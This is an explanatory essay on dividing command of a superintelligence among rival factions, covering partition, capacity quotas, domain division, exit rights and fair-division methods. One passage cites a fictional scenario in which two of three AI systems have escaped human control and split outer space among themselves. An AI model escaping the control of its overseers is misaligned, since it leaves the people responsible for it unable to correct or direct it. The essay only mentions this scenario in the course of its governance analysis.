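# Dividing a superintelligence among rival commanders: partition, capacity shares and the right to leave

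## What can be divided when several parties command one superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. One company or government might build and command such a system alone, or several might pool their money, chips and researchers and command it together. The parties whose orders the system carries out are its principals. When principals disagree about what to order, they can bargain over each dispute as it comes. They can also divide the system, or what it acts on, so that each directs a part without asking the others. Division can range from a timetable for shared machines to a complete split into separate systems.

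Suppose that three factions, A, B and C, jointly command one superintelligence. A supplied 50% of its hardware, B 30% and C 20%, and their votes follow the same proportions. The system obeys any order backed by more than half the votes, and no others. A wants to spend the next decade building industry in space, and B wants to spend it on medicine. C wants to restore damaged ecosystems and keep everyone's machines out of one large stretch of wilderness. A has exactly half the votes, so it can block any order but can't pass one alone. The same is true of B and C together. A could form a majority with either B or C, but neither will accept its terms, so the three are deadlocked.

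Parties with such different aims could still have good reasons to share a system. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives a mostly commercial reason, which is that those who pooled data, computing resources or research talent will want the profits to reach the whole group. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, adds a strategic reason. If rivals can share control of one system, they have less cause to race each other to build the first.

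### Why the parties might divide

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes an early version of the problem, in which two nations decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. It also gives the example of a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands. If the two owners cannot agree on a policy for the machine, each may prefer a separate one, and the harder it is to bargain, the sooner they will stop trying. Critch's nations have not built anything yet, so either can leave and start again. Because A, B and C already share a system, any machine that C takes for itself has to come out of that one, and somebody has to settle how much C may take.

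Division is attractive because it needs far fewer agreements. Under joint command, the factions must agree on the space programme, its budget and every large revision, and then do the same for medicine and the wilderness. If they divide, they need one agreement about who gets what, and faction A no longer has to persuade faction B that factories in orbit are worth having.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a deal of this kind between states, in which the United States and China agree on a fixed split of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come to dominate. One safeguard it discusses is limiting such deals to ownership and leaving out plans for using the resources. But it also suggests possible restrictions on use, such as a ban on building weapons. Each such restriction brings back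 a little of the old problem, because the parties must again agree on what anyone may do.

Some disputes cannot be settled by dividing computing capacity. C can make some progress on restoring ecosystems with a fifth of the hardware, but it also wants A and B to keep their machines out of the wilderness. More computing time will not help C with that, though control of the land might. If C objected to any industry in space, no division would satisfy it unless it also had a say over A's part.

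### What there is to divide

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, the knowledge used to test and improve them, and energy. A, B and C could divide several of these. They could also divide the physical world their system acts on, and the right to decide.

Computing time is the easiest thing to divide. Garrido-Merchán notes that chips are easy to detect, count and deny to someone, so the factions can meter what each one uses. C could receive a fifth of the hours on every machine, or all the hours on a fifth of the machines. The second arrangement would in principle let C put a fence around its machines. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for other governments,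 which may use it to run and adapt the leading American model. Many governments turn the offer down because they would depend on the country that owns the machines.

The trained model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training has fixed. The factions could each take a full copy, or they could keep one copy under joint guard and divide only its use.

A less tangible option is to divide decisions by subject. A might have final authority over space, B over medicine and C over the environment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a modest version of this, in which the United States can settle most questions by itself but needs its partners' consent on a short list that includes releasing the weights and choosing the values the system is to follow. But subjects overlap. If B wants to make drugs in an orbital factory,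 both A and B can claim the decision. The factions would also need a separate rule for how much of the hardware each subject gets.

Dividing territory and raw materials avoids the first of these difficulties, since a physical border is usually easier to draw than a boundary between topics. The factions could divide land, ore, sunlight or regions of space, and the system would follow A's orders in one place and C's in another. In the AI Futures Project scenario, three AI systems divide outer space 50%, 25% and 25%. Two of the three have escaped human control, so the scenario illustrates what such a split might look like but is little evidence of how one would work with obedient systems.

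Last, the factions can divide the keys. The simplest case in *ARCHES* is a computer that will not run a program until several users have each entered a password. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for any arrangement in which a model trains or runs only if all the parties agree. The keys may even be pieces of the model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed cutting up the weights and giving each party one part. A party might retrain the missing part for itself, so they measured how much training it takes to restore an incomplete model's performance. The number of missing weights mattered less than their type and position in the network. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. That condition probably holds for a superintelligence, at least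 at first, but they ran their tests on the small networks of 2018, and a faction with plenty of chips and strong AI help might find it easy to retrain the missing part.

Unlike everything else on the list, a key gives its holder nothing to direct. C can use its key to stop the system but not to get an ecosystem restored. Requiring all three keys for every order would make the deadlock worse than before, and *ARCHES* warns that parties with such powers might shut a system down so often that it is no longer worth sharing. Keys make more sense as protection for a division the factions have already agreed on, for instance by requiring all three keys to change the quotas.

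### Copying the model and splitting the machines

Model weights are non-rival in the economist's sense, because A, B and C can each use a copy without taking anything from the others, and making a copy costs almost nothing. Hardware is rival, since a chip that is working for A is not working for C, and the same goes for land. Garrido-Merchán classes computing power as the most clearly rival of the five layers and energy as rival without qualification. Dividing the software therefore creates more superintelligences, each of which has less to run on if the factions also divide the hardware.

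How much less each party's system can do after a split depends on the work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, which could work on unrelated tasks or all together. If the joint hardware runs one million instances and is split in proportion to contributions, A can run 500,000, B 300,000 and C 200,000. For work that consists of many separate tasks, C can then do a fifth of what the joint system could.

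On a single hard problem the loss may be milder. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the computing power that goes into a model's main training phase (pre-training) with the power it uses while it works on a task (inference). Counting both in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

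C has a fifth of the former inference power, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude less. Multiplying by 0.7 gives a loss of 0.49 orders of magnitude, as if C's model had received about 32% of the original training. The same calculation gives 43% for B and 62% for A. Ord warns against relying on such formulas, because extra thinking helps far more with some tasks than with others, and he was writing about the systems of early 2025. For a superintelligence, the figures are at best a hint that the smallest shareholder would still command a formidable system.

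The number of copies a party controls is only a rough guide to how much useful work it can get from them. That may also depend on local information, special tools and permissions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Systems built on the same model may also share its weaknesses, so a flaw that A discovers in its own system after the split is probably in C's too.

Division also increases the computing power needed for improvement. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, computing power used to train a model is not available to run "digital workers", and bigger models tie up more of it. The joint system trains each new generation once. Three separate factions would each have to train their own, with a smaller stock of chips, unless they went back to training together.

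A copy of the weights alone, however, may be worth little. Ord points out that someone who steals a model that needs a lot of computing power must still pay to run it. Likewise, if C left with the weights but no machines, it would own a superintelligence it could hardly run.

Whether A, B and C have one superintelligence or three depends on how many separate commands have their own hardware. Copies with identical weights can still be separate systems. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, a copy that starts from a different prompt might have very different goals. Two copies under hostile commanders are rival systems, though even a million copies can act as a single system if they answer to one joint command.

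### Four arrangements

The factions could combine these divisible things in many ways, but most of the combinations come down to four arrangements.

A capacity share is a fixed fraction of a shared system's capacity that a faction may use for its own orders. Capacity here means all the scarce resources the system uses to act, namely computing hardware, energy, robots and factories. Domain division gives each faction the final say over some subjects or places but keeps a single system. A partition splits the system into separate systems, each with its own hardware and a single commander. An exit right is a faction's standing right to leave the joint arrangement with an agreed share.

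The table runs from the arrangement that leaves C most dependent on the others to the one that leaves it least.

| Arrangement | What C has | What C still depends on | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity share | A fifth of the system's capacity, for any purpose the common rules allow | The common system and whoever runs it | New quotas |
| Domain division | The last word on ecosystems, or within a territory | The common system, and respect for the boundary | New rules, plus a settlement over whatever C has built |
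| Exit right | A say in the joint system, and a way out | The others' willingness to hand over the share when C asks | Before use, an amendment; after use, the same as partition |
| Partition | Its own machines, its own copy of the weights, sole command | Restraint on the part of A and B | The consent of every commander |

The order is not strict, because dividing domains by territory can leave a faction nearly as independent as partition does if most of the robots and power plants are on its land. An exit right differs in kind from the other three, because C can hold one alongside a capacity share or a domain and may never use it. Part of its value to C is that C can threaten to leave. Companies have long had something similar. *ARCHES* mentions the standard bylaws that set out, before any dispute, how a director may leave.

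Partition is the hardest division to reverse, largely because the weights are easy to copy. The factions could bring their machines back to one place and count them, but they could not easily prove that nobody had kept a copy of the weights. By then each commander would also have a superintelligence to help it refuse to reunite.

### Whether division starts a new contest

Dividing a superintelligence could end the quarrel over command but start a contest between separately commanded superintelligences. Capacity shares and domain division keep one system, so they carry this risk mainly if they break down. Partition carries it from the first day, and an exit right carries it from the day somebody leaves. Critch and the later *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) treat separate systems as the bad outcome that joint ownership is meant to prevent, since nations without a joint system might fall into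 an arms race. But the nations in those papers build their systems in haste and without a settlement, whereas A, B and C would be dividing a finished system on agreed terms. That might go better, or it might only mean that the rivals start out stronger.

Few authors address this exact case. Critch studies how to make joint command work. Forethought's article on early agreements deals with great powers that divide future resources, but those powers do not start with joint command of a single system, and Forethought concedes that the means of enforcing such a deal would be relatively untested. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which draws on a 1960s satellite consortium, leaves voting shares, benefit sharing and enforcement to future work. Much of the evidence on whether a divided superintelligence would stay at peace therefore comes by analogy from the theory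 of fair division and the breakup of states.

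## The case for dividing instead of deciding together

As long as A, B and C command one system together, any of them could end up with nothing. If C gave in and always voted with A, the two would have 70% of the votes and B would never pass another order. One faction might also take over the machines. A division agreed in advance gives each faction less than sole command would, but it guarantees each of them something. The arguments for division mostly rely on the large assumption that the factions will keep to such an agreement.

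### Insurance against losing everything

In an appendix to Forethought's article on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse calculates how much a guarantee of this kind is worth. In his example, the United States and China are heading for a contest that will give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values its resources at their base-10 logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

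Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Winning has a value of log 10,000 = 4 and losing a value of log 1 = 0, so the contest has an expected value of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. To turn these values back into resources, Moorhouse asks what guaranteed amount each side would find exactly as good as the contest. This amount is the side's certainty equivalent:

United States: 10^(4p)

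China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds both come to 10² = 100 units, so each side would swap its half chance of 10,000 units for anything above 100 guaranteed. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains once both sides have received their certainty equivalents:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | Share of the total |
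|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Both sides prefer an even split to a contest as long as the stronger side's chance of winning is below about 92%. Above that, the stronger side values the contest at more than 5,000 units, and at 99% it will accept no less than about 91% of the total.

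The same arithmetic applies to three parties. Suppose A, B and C hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, and each expects to end up in sole command with a probability equal to its vote share, while the other two keep 1 unit each. The certainty equivalents for A, B and C are then about 100, 16 and 6 units. A split of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 is far better for all of them.

Moorhouse also argues that the parties should settle early. If both sides already use all the information they have, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. But the odds will move, and because the surplus is a concave function of p, a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards them increases it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, which makes the surplus about 8,400 units, and upcoming news is equally likely to change that chance to 65% or 95%. The surplus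 will then be either 9,600 or 3,700, which is about 6,600 on average.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. If the two sides always shared the surplus equally, the United States would get about 5,800 units from a deal today but would value waiting for a deal after the news at about 6,500. China would get 4,200 today and would value waiting at only 3,000. Together, they value waiting at 9,500, but a deal today gives them 10,000 units to share. China can therefore offer the United States 6,750 now and keep 3,250, which leaves both better off than waiting.

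Waiting may let the parties learn what they want, a benefit the model leaves out. Moorhouse regards this as the main objection to early deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people had little experience of shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A faction that doesn't yet understand what a distant galaxy is good for could make the same mistake. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of their future resources anyone may commit, perhaps to 10%, which would reduce the damage but also the insurance that early deals provide.

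The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds. If each believed its own chance was 95%, each would demand 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. In the model, a division can still work if both are somewhat overconfident. If each put its own chance at 90%, their demands would total only 7,962.

Much more depends on the logarithm. The table below repeats the calculation at even odds for other ways of valuing resources, with rounded figures.

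| How the two sides value resources | Least each accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the logarithm | 100 and 100 | 9,800 |
| Both by the square root | 2,550 and 2,550 | 4,900 |
| One by the logarithm, one in proportion to the amount | 100 and 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Both in proportion to the amount | 5,000 and 5,000 | None |
| Both by the square | 7,071 and 7,071 | None (4,142 units short) |

Linear, or risk-neutral, parties value resources in proportion to the amount, so they gain nothing from having their share guaranteed. They value a 50% chance of 10,000 units the same as a guaranteed 5,000. They can still gain from a deal if fighting would destroy resources. If it destroyed a fifth of the 10,000 units, the winner would get 8,000, so each side, with an even chance of winning, would accept 4,000. A deal would therefore leave another 2,000 units for them to share.

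Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that one risk-averse party is enough for a bargain, as with insurance companies and their customers. Some agents would still refuse. For example, someone who believed that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would rather gamble on getting all the matter in the reachable universe than accept half of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

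It is hard to say which row of the table fits A, B and C, because C's ecosystems need a limited amount of land and computing power, while A's industry could use almost any amount. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to expect more linear preferences in a very rich world. People first satisfy the wants that fade quickly as they get more, which leaves wants that fade slowly or not at all, such as owning more galaxies or having more monuments than a rival. If so, the insurance argument is strong for the first small part of what a superintelligence could produce, since nobody wants to be left with 1 unit, but much weaker for the rest.

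Different attitudes to risk also let parties trade after they have divided. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob each own half of a future total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie values her half in proportion to the amount, and Bob values his by the logarithm. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66 units, and Bob's certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A and C could strike a similar bargain over how much industry turns out to be possible in space, provided each has its own share to pledge.

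Moorhouse's model compares a split with a contest that somebody wins outright, whereas A, B and C are choosing between a split and joint command. A joint command that reliably gave every faction some influence would also protect them from that contest. So the model supports some kind of settlement, but it supports division in particular only if joint command is likely to break down, or if a stable majority could use it to shut out the same faction year after year.

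### Giving each faction what it values most

Even parties that don't mind risk can gain from a division if they want different things. Tomasik imagines one group that wants planets for their iron and carbon, and another that wants stars for their energy. If each got half of everything, both would want to swap.

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure, adjusted winner, that finds such swaps for two parties and several goods. Each party distributes 100 points among the goods according to how much it wants them. Suppose A and B leave C aside for now and divide Earth, the distant galaxies and the computing power for research. A wants its industry in space mainly to supply Earth. B wants to fill the galaxies with long and healthy lives.

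| | A's points | B's points | Final division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 60 | 20 | All to A |
| Distant galaxies | 10 | 50 | All to B |
| Research computing | 30 | 30 | One third to A, two thirds to B |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points, so A gets Earth and has 60 points, and B gets the galaxies and has 50. They tie on computing. In NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a guide to the procedure, a tied item goes to the party that is behind, which takes B up to 80. Now B is ahead and has to hand something back. It starts with the item for which its own points are lowest relative to A's. That ratio is 50/10 = 5 for the galaxies and 30/30 = 1 for computing, so B gives up some computing. If it hands over a fraction q, the two totals are equal when

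60 + 30q = 80 − 30q

which gives q = 1/3. Each party then holds 70 of its own points. If they had cut everything in half, each would have held 50.

Each party values its own share at 70 points and the other's at 30. The division is therefore equitable, because both value their own shares equally, and envy-free, which means that neither would rather have the other's share. It is also Pareto optimal, since no change could help one party without hurting the other. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) proved in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that no other procedure that splits at most one item is always both equitable and Pareto optimal. The reason can be seen by ranking the items by how strongly A prefers them compared with B, which gives the order Earth, computing, galaxies. If A held part of the galaxies while B held part of Earth, both could gain by trading, so an efficient division has to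 cut this list at one point and give A everything before the cut. Only one cut gives both parties the same number of points.

Lawyers and political scientists have proposed the adjusted winner procedure for divorces, border conflicts and water disputes. Aziz and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the agreement Israel and Egypt reached during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what the procedure would have produced.

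The guarantees hold only if both parties report their values honestly. If B knew A's points, it could report 59 for Earth, 11 for the galaxies and 30 for computing. A would still win Earth and B the galaxies, but B would have gained very little by its reported points. To even out the reported totals, B would also receive all the computing and about 16% of Earth, bringing it to 83 of its true points, while A would drop to 50. Misreporting is risky, though, because if A had reported 58, 12 and 30, B would have lost the galaxies and received about 85% of Earth, which is worth only 17 points to it.

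A superintelligence might be good at guessing a rival's points, so this could be a serious weakness. But Aziz and colleagues prove that a party that reports honestly always gets at least half of the total by its own count, whatever the other party does. They also prove that, with a suitable rule for ties, the stable outcomes of strategic reporting are still envy-free and Pareto optimal, and keep at least three quarters of the combined value of the honest outcome. An honest A therefore does no worse than it would with equal halves, but in the worst case it could still lose everything it hoped to gain from having different tastes.

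The standard version gives both parties equal claims. If their claims are unequal, they can stop transferring items when their points are in the ratio of the claims. If A and B had claims of 5 to 3, in line with the hardware they supplied, B would hand over about 92% of the computing, leaving A with 87.5 points and B with 52.5. Dividing every item 5 to 3 would have given them 62.5 and 37.5. Including C again is harder because with three parties there is no longer a single list to cut.

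The method also assumes that the values of different items add up. This is false if one item is useless without another, as chips would be for B if A got all the power stations. Some items are also difficult to split. Sun and Talmon (2026) propose an extension in which the parties sell some of the items and share the proceeds, but probably no one could buy half of Earth from two factions that own a superintelligence.

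### Near and distant resources

The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the whole future. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing in the universe. Mundane values mostly concern physical things nearby and the next few generations, and a moderate amount of resources satisfies them. Exotic values have no such limit and give equal weight to all times. The essay proposes giving Earth and its surroundings to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones, so that each kind is about 99% satisfied.

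A footnote gives a numerical example. The mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. Each side gets a value of 50.5 if they split each kind of resource in half, but 100 if each takes all of the kind it prefers. Two standard rules from bargaining theory, one maximising the product of the parties' gains and the other equalising their proportional gains, both select the second division.

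Forethought describes a similar bargain in *Convergence and Compromise*, in which most people turn the Milky Way into a pleasant version of ordinary life and a smaller group that wants to maximise total wellbeing takes all the other galaxies within reach. The majority hardly misses what it gives up, though that is almost all the reachable space. *Stratified Utopia* acknowledges that there is something troubling about one side taking 99% of the stars, but questions whether stars are the right measure of fairness, just as gold and land proved poor measures of economic value.

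The border could also be a date. Mundane values could have everything for the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards. The essay argues for a border in space instead, because with a date somebody must eventually tell the people on Earth that their time is up.

The essay gives its own proposal a probability of only about 5%. It multiplies four guesses: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that their holders still want different things by then (45%), and that the division lasts (30%). The numbers are rough, but the third condition matters for any division based on tastes. If A told its superintelligence to make as much money as possible, the system would pursue the distant galaxies too, although A has no particular use for them. People who care about status might want more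 galaxies because their neighbours have some.

Trade also does little for parties that want the same resources for slightly different purposes. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob care most about worshipping different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a bargain with Claudia than from one with Bob. If A, B and C all wanted as much computing power as possible, each for its own projects, dividing resources by preference would give them little more than equal treatment.

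### A hedge against one mistaken ruler

Insurance and trade give the factions reasons to divide. An outsider might also prefer several commanders to one, because a single commander could be wrong about what is worth doing. Moorhouse warns that a lone autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them no other society to move to. With even two systems, people could compare them and the two commanders could trade.

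Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many powerholders would be best. In its main model, "bodhisattvas" would devote vast resources to whatever is in fact morally right, and "rivals" would devote them to something incompatible with it. "Easygoers" are content with a good life close to home. The easygoers leave the distant resources to the others, so the fraction of the possible value that the world achieves is

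bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals)

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler is then almost certainly an easygoer, and the distant resources do almost no good. With 10,000 powerholders, the chance of at least one bodhisattva is about 63%. Once there are enough powerholders that both types are almost sure to be present, adding more changes the expected result very little.

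Having more powerholders also raises the risk that one of them will start a wasteful race for space or, if physics allows it, threaten to destroy the universe to extort concessions. When Forethought adds a small proportion of these "destroyers" to the model, extra powerholders stop helping at around 10,000. Across all its models, it puts the best number between 10,000 and a million. It stresses that these figures are very sensitive to guesses about how common each type of person is, and suspects that the true optimum is higher.

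None of this is a strong argument for dividing a superintelligence among three commanders. If A, B and C were single individuals, the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva would be about 0.03%, compared with 0.01% for one ruler. The chance is higher if the factions are countries whose citizens have a real say, but then much of the diversity comes from how each country governs itself. The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, but partners who built a superintelligence together may be more alike.

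A small number of commanders could also help by arguing with each other. A sole ruler may end up surrounded by dependents who never disagree. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such arguments to come from going from one powerholder to tens or hundreds, or from one like-minded group to several. But the powerholders have to keep talking to each other, and they might instead withdraw into circles of friends and flattering AI systems. Partition would make withdrawing easier, because A can ignore B's objections when it has its own superintelligence, whereas under joint command it has to listen to them before acting.

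Joint command is worse for diversity in a different respect, because a majority can ban something that it has little interest in but a minority values highly, as *Convergence and Compromise* points out. A and B could vote to end C's restoration projects simply because they had other uses for the land. Under a division, C could continue the projects and perhaps persuade the others later by showing them the results. The hedge therefore works best when each holder has real freedom on its own territory and all of them stay in contact, which they would need to do anyway to pay for goods that everyone values.

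### When a faction cares about the others' territory

It is easiest to find a division that satisfies everyone if each faction cares only about its own part. Most work on fair division assumes this, according to *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021). The "externalities" in the title are the effects of one party's share on another's satisfaction, and for a superintelligence they could be enormous.

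Tomasik gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Suppose C belongs to the first group and B comes to agree with the second. Each gets 100 points for getting its way everywhere and 0 for getting it nowhere. If C controls a fraction x of the wild land, then C has 100x points and B has 100(1 − x). The total is 100 wherever they draw the border, whereas A and B had a total of 140 in the example with Earth and the galaxies. An even split gives B and C 50 points each, the same as their expected score from tossing a coin for all the land.

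Division hardly helps people who find it unbearable that a certain thing happens anywhere, because it can still happen across the border. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others, so no compromise between them is possible. The author replied that people with such unusual moral views mostly care about distant resources, and that direct clashes over Earth are rare. But the author had no good answer for a value system that is satisfied only if there is no suffering anywhere on Earth. The author also raised a more familiar conflict over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque had to make way for it.

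Externalities also complicate the mathematics of fairness. When parties care only about their own shares, removing an item from an envied share always reduces the envy. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* notes that this is no longer true once they care about each other's shares. Without externalities, indivisible items can always be distributed so that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied share. According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (2026), earlier work established the same result with externalities for two parties, and for three only under restrictive conditions. For B and C, the lack of a fair division is the smaller problem, because they can split the land fairly and both be miserable.

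They might do better by bargaining over what happens on the land. Tomasik suggests that the welfarists could remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Some ecologists might also accept lifelike robots in place of some real animals. Each side could then be about 60% satisfied, which is better than 50%, but B and C would have to agree species by species on how to run the wilderness, the kind of joint decision that division was meant to avoid.

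Or one faction could offer the other something in return for changing what it does. In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses the term for exchanges that leave both parties thinking that the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. B could offer C some of its galaxies if C reduced the suffering in its forests. This works better for some values than for others. According to Tomasik, offering people money for something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred thing for another.

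Payments of this kind also give people a reason to extort each other. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Division could make this easier, because Alice would have her own territory and superintelligence, and Bob would have no vote on how she used them. If bad outcomes count for much more than good ones, a few threats that are carried out could cancel most of the value of the arrangement.

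The more promising reply is to attach side constraints to every share, limiting what its holder may do with it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea for settlements around other stars. Each settlement could govern itself as it liked, as long as it respected the property of others, did nothing that could destroy the universe and did not create suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI system at each settlement would enforce these rules. Under such constraints, Alice could no longer get others to pay her by threatening to torture billions of animals.

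A, B and C could write a similar code for themselves. It could easily include C's wish to keep everyone's machines out of one stretch of wilderness, because A and B lose little by building elsewhere. But the factions would have to allow inspections of what they do on their own territory, possibly including every large industrial site. They would also risk locking in a bad rule for a very long time. The code would block moral progress if it were too broad and leave loopholes if it were too narrow. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcing system could do nothing except enforce the agreed code.

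Side constraints work well for acts that almost nobody wants to commit and that others would find terrible. They don't help much when one faction considers another's ideal an atrocity. C would never sign a code that treated ordinary wild nature as suffering on an astronomical scale, and B would see little point in a code that didn't. The two would have to settle that question before dividing the land, or one of them would have to tolerate what the other does across the border.

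## Sharing one system's capacity by fixed quotas

A, B and C could also keep the superintelligence undivided and hold capacity shares in it, with fixed quotas of 50%, 30% and 20%. They would all use the same model and machines, and the same list of forbidden requests would apply to everyone. Within those limits, C could use its 20% to restore ecosystems even if A and B considered that a waste of robots.

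Unlike a partition, quotas would spare the factions the cost of separate training and let one safety team watch all the machines. But C would depend on whoever controls the machines.

### Votes, use and profit

C's 20% share in a common system can mean 20% of the votes on the common rules, 20% of the machine time for its own orders, or 20% of the profit.

If C had only votes, it could lose every ballot and never get an hour of machine time. A share of the profits alone would let it try to buy time, but A and B might outbid it or refuse to sell. Only a share of use lets C use the system directly to restore its forests. C would still want some say over the rules, because otherwise A and B could cut its quota or ban its projects.

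In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) deliberately separates votes from profit. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid for. Bostrom imagines a company that builds it and sells shares to investors worldwide. Every share earns the same profit, but a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. A founder with one share of the top class would have as many votes as an investor with 1,000 ordinary shares, but a thousandth of that investor's profit. Neither shareholder has a right to use the system. Even if a foreign country owned 20% of the company, the host government could forbid the company to sell that country its best products.

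### How to measure a fifth of a system

The factions can't measure capacity just by counting chips, because most work needs several resources at once, such as chips, memory, energy and robots, and different kinds of work need them in different proportions. If C got a fifth of everything, many of its chips might sit idle because it had run out of robots.

Data centres have the same problem on a smaller scale. One natural solution is to add up each user's percentages of all the resources and make the totals equal, but this can leave a user worse off than an even split would. The slide presentation *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives an example in which two users share 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of the second's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Equal totals allow the first user 15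 tasks and the second 20. The first user then holds only 43% of each resource, and could have run 17.5 tasks with half of each. A faction in that position would have a good reason to demand a partition.

To avoid this, *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a different rule. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks take up the largest fraction of. The rule gives every user the same fraction of its own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

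In the standard example, two users have equal claims to a machine with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Let them be A and B, leaving C aside for now. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors. If A runs a tasks and B runs b, then

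processors: a + 3b ≤ 9

memory: 4a + b ≤ 18

equal dominant shares: 2a/9 = b/3

The last line gives b = 2a/3. Substituting this into the first line gives a = 3 and b = 2, so each user holds two thirds of its dominant resource. If they had split the machine in half, each would have had 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for A to run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5. Pooling lets each run a third more tasks. Pooling leaves 4 GB of memory idle, but neither user can use it because all nine processors are busy.

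*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) extends the rule to users with unequal claims, such as A, B and C. Suppose their system consists of chips and robots. A's work uses 1% of the chips for every 5% of the robots, B's uses 3% of the chips for every 1% of the robots, and C's uses 2% of the chips for every 5% of the robots. With claims of 50%, 30% and 20%, the rule gives the following result.

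| Faction | What it could use of a separate share | What it can use of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% of the robots, 10% of the chips | 62.5% of the robots, 12.5% of the chips |
| B | 30% of the chips, 10% of the robots | 37.5% of the chips, 12.5% of the robots |
| C | 20% of the robots, 8% of the chips | 25% of the robots, 10% of the chips |

Every faction can do a quarter more than it could alone. The gain comes from using robots that B would have left idle, so it depends on the factions having different needs. If all three needed robots most, each could do no more than it could alone. After a partition, the factions might recover some of the gain by renting robots to each other, but they would have to trust their rivals with them.

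### Four guarantees and what hostility does to them

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule has four properties, and Parkes and colleagues proved that all four survive unequal claims:

- Sharing incentives: nobody gets less done than it could with a separate share of every resource.
- Strategyproofness: nobody can get more done by lying about what its tasks need, whatever the others report.
- Envy-freeness, which adjusted winner also provides. With unequal claims, the rule first scales the other user's holding to size, so C compares its own share with two fifths of A's.
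- Pareto optimality, also familiar from adjusted winner: nothing useful goes to waste.

Strategyproofness matters because people game quotas. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time. Some users ran useless programs just to keep the processors working.

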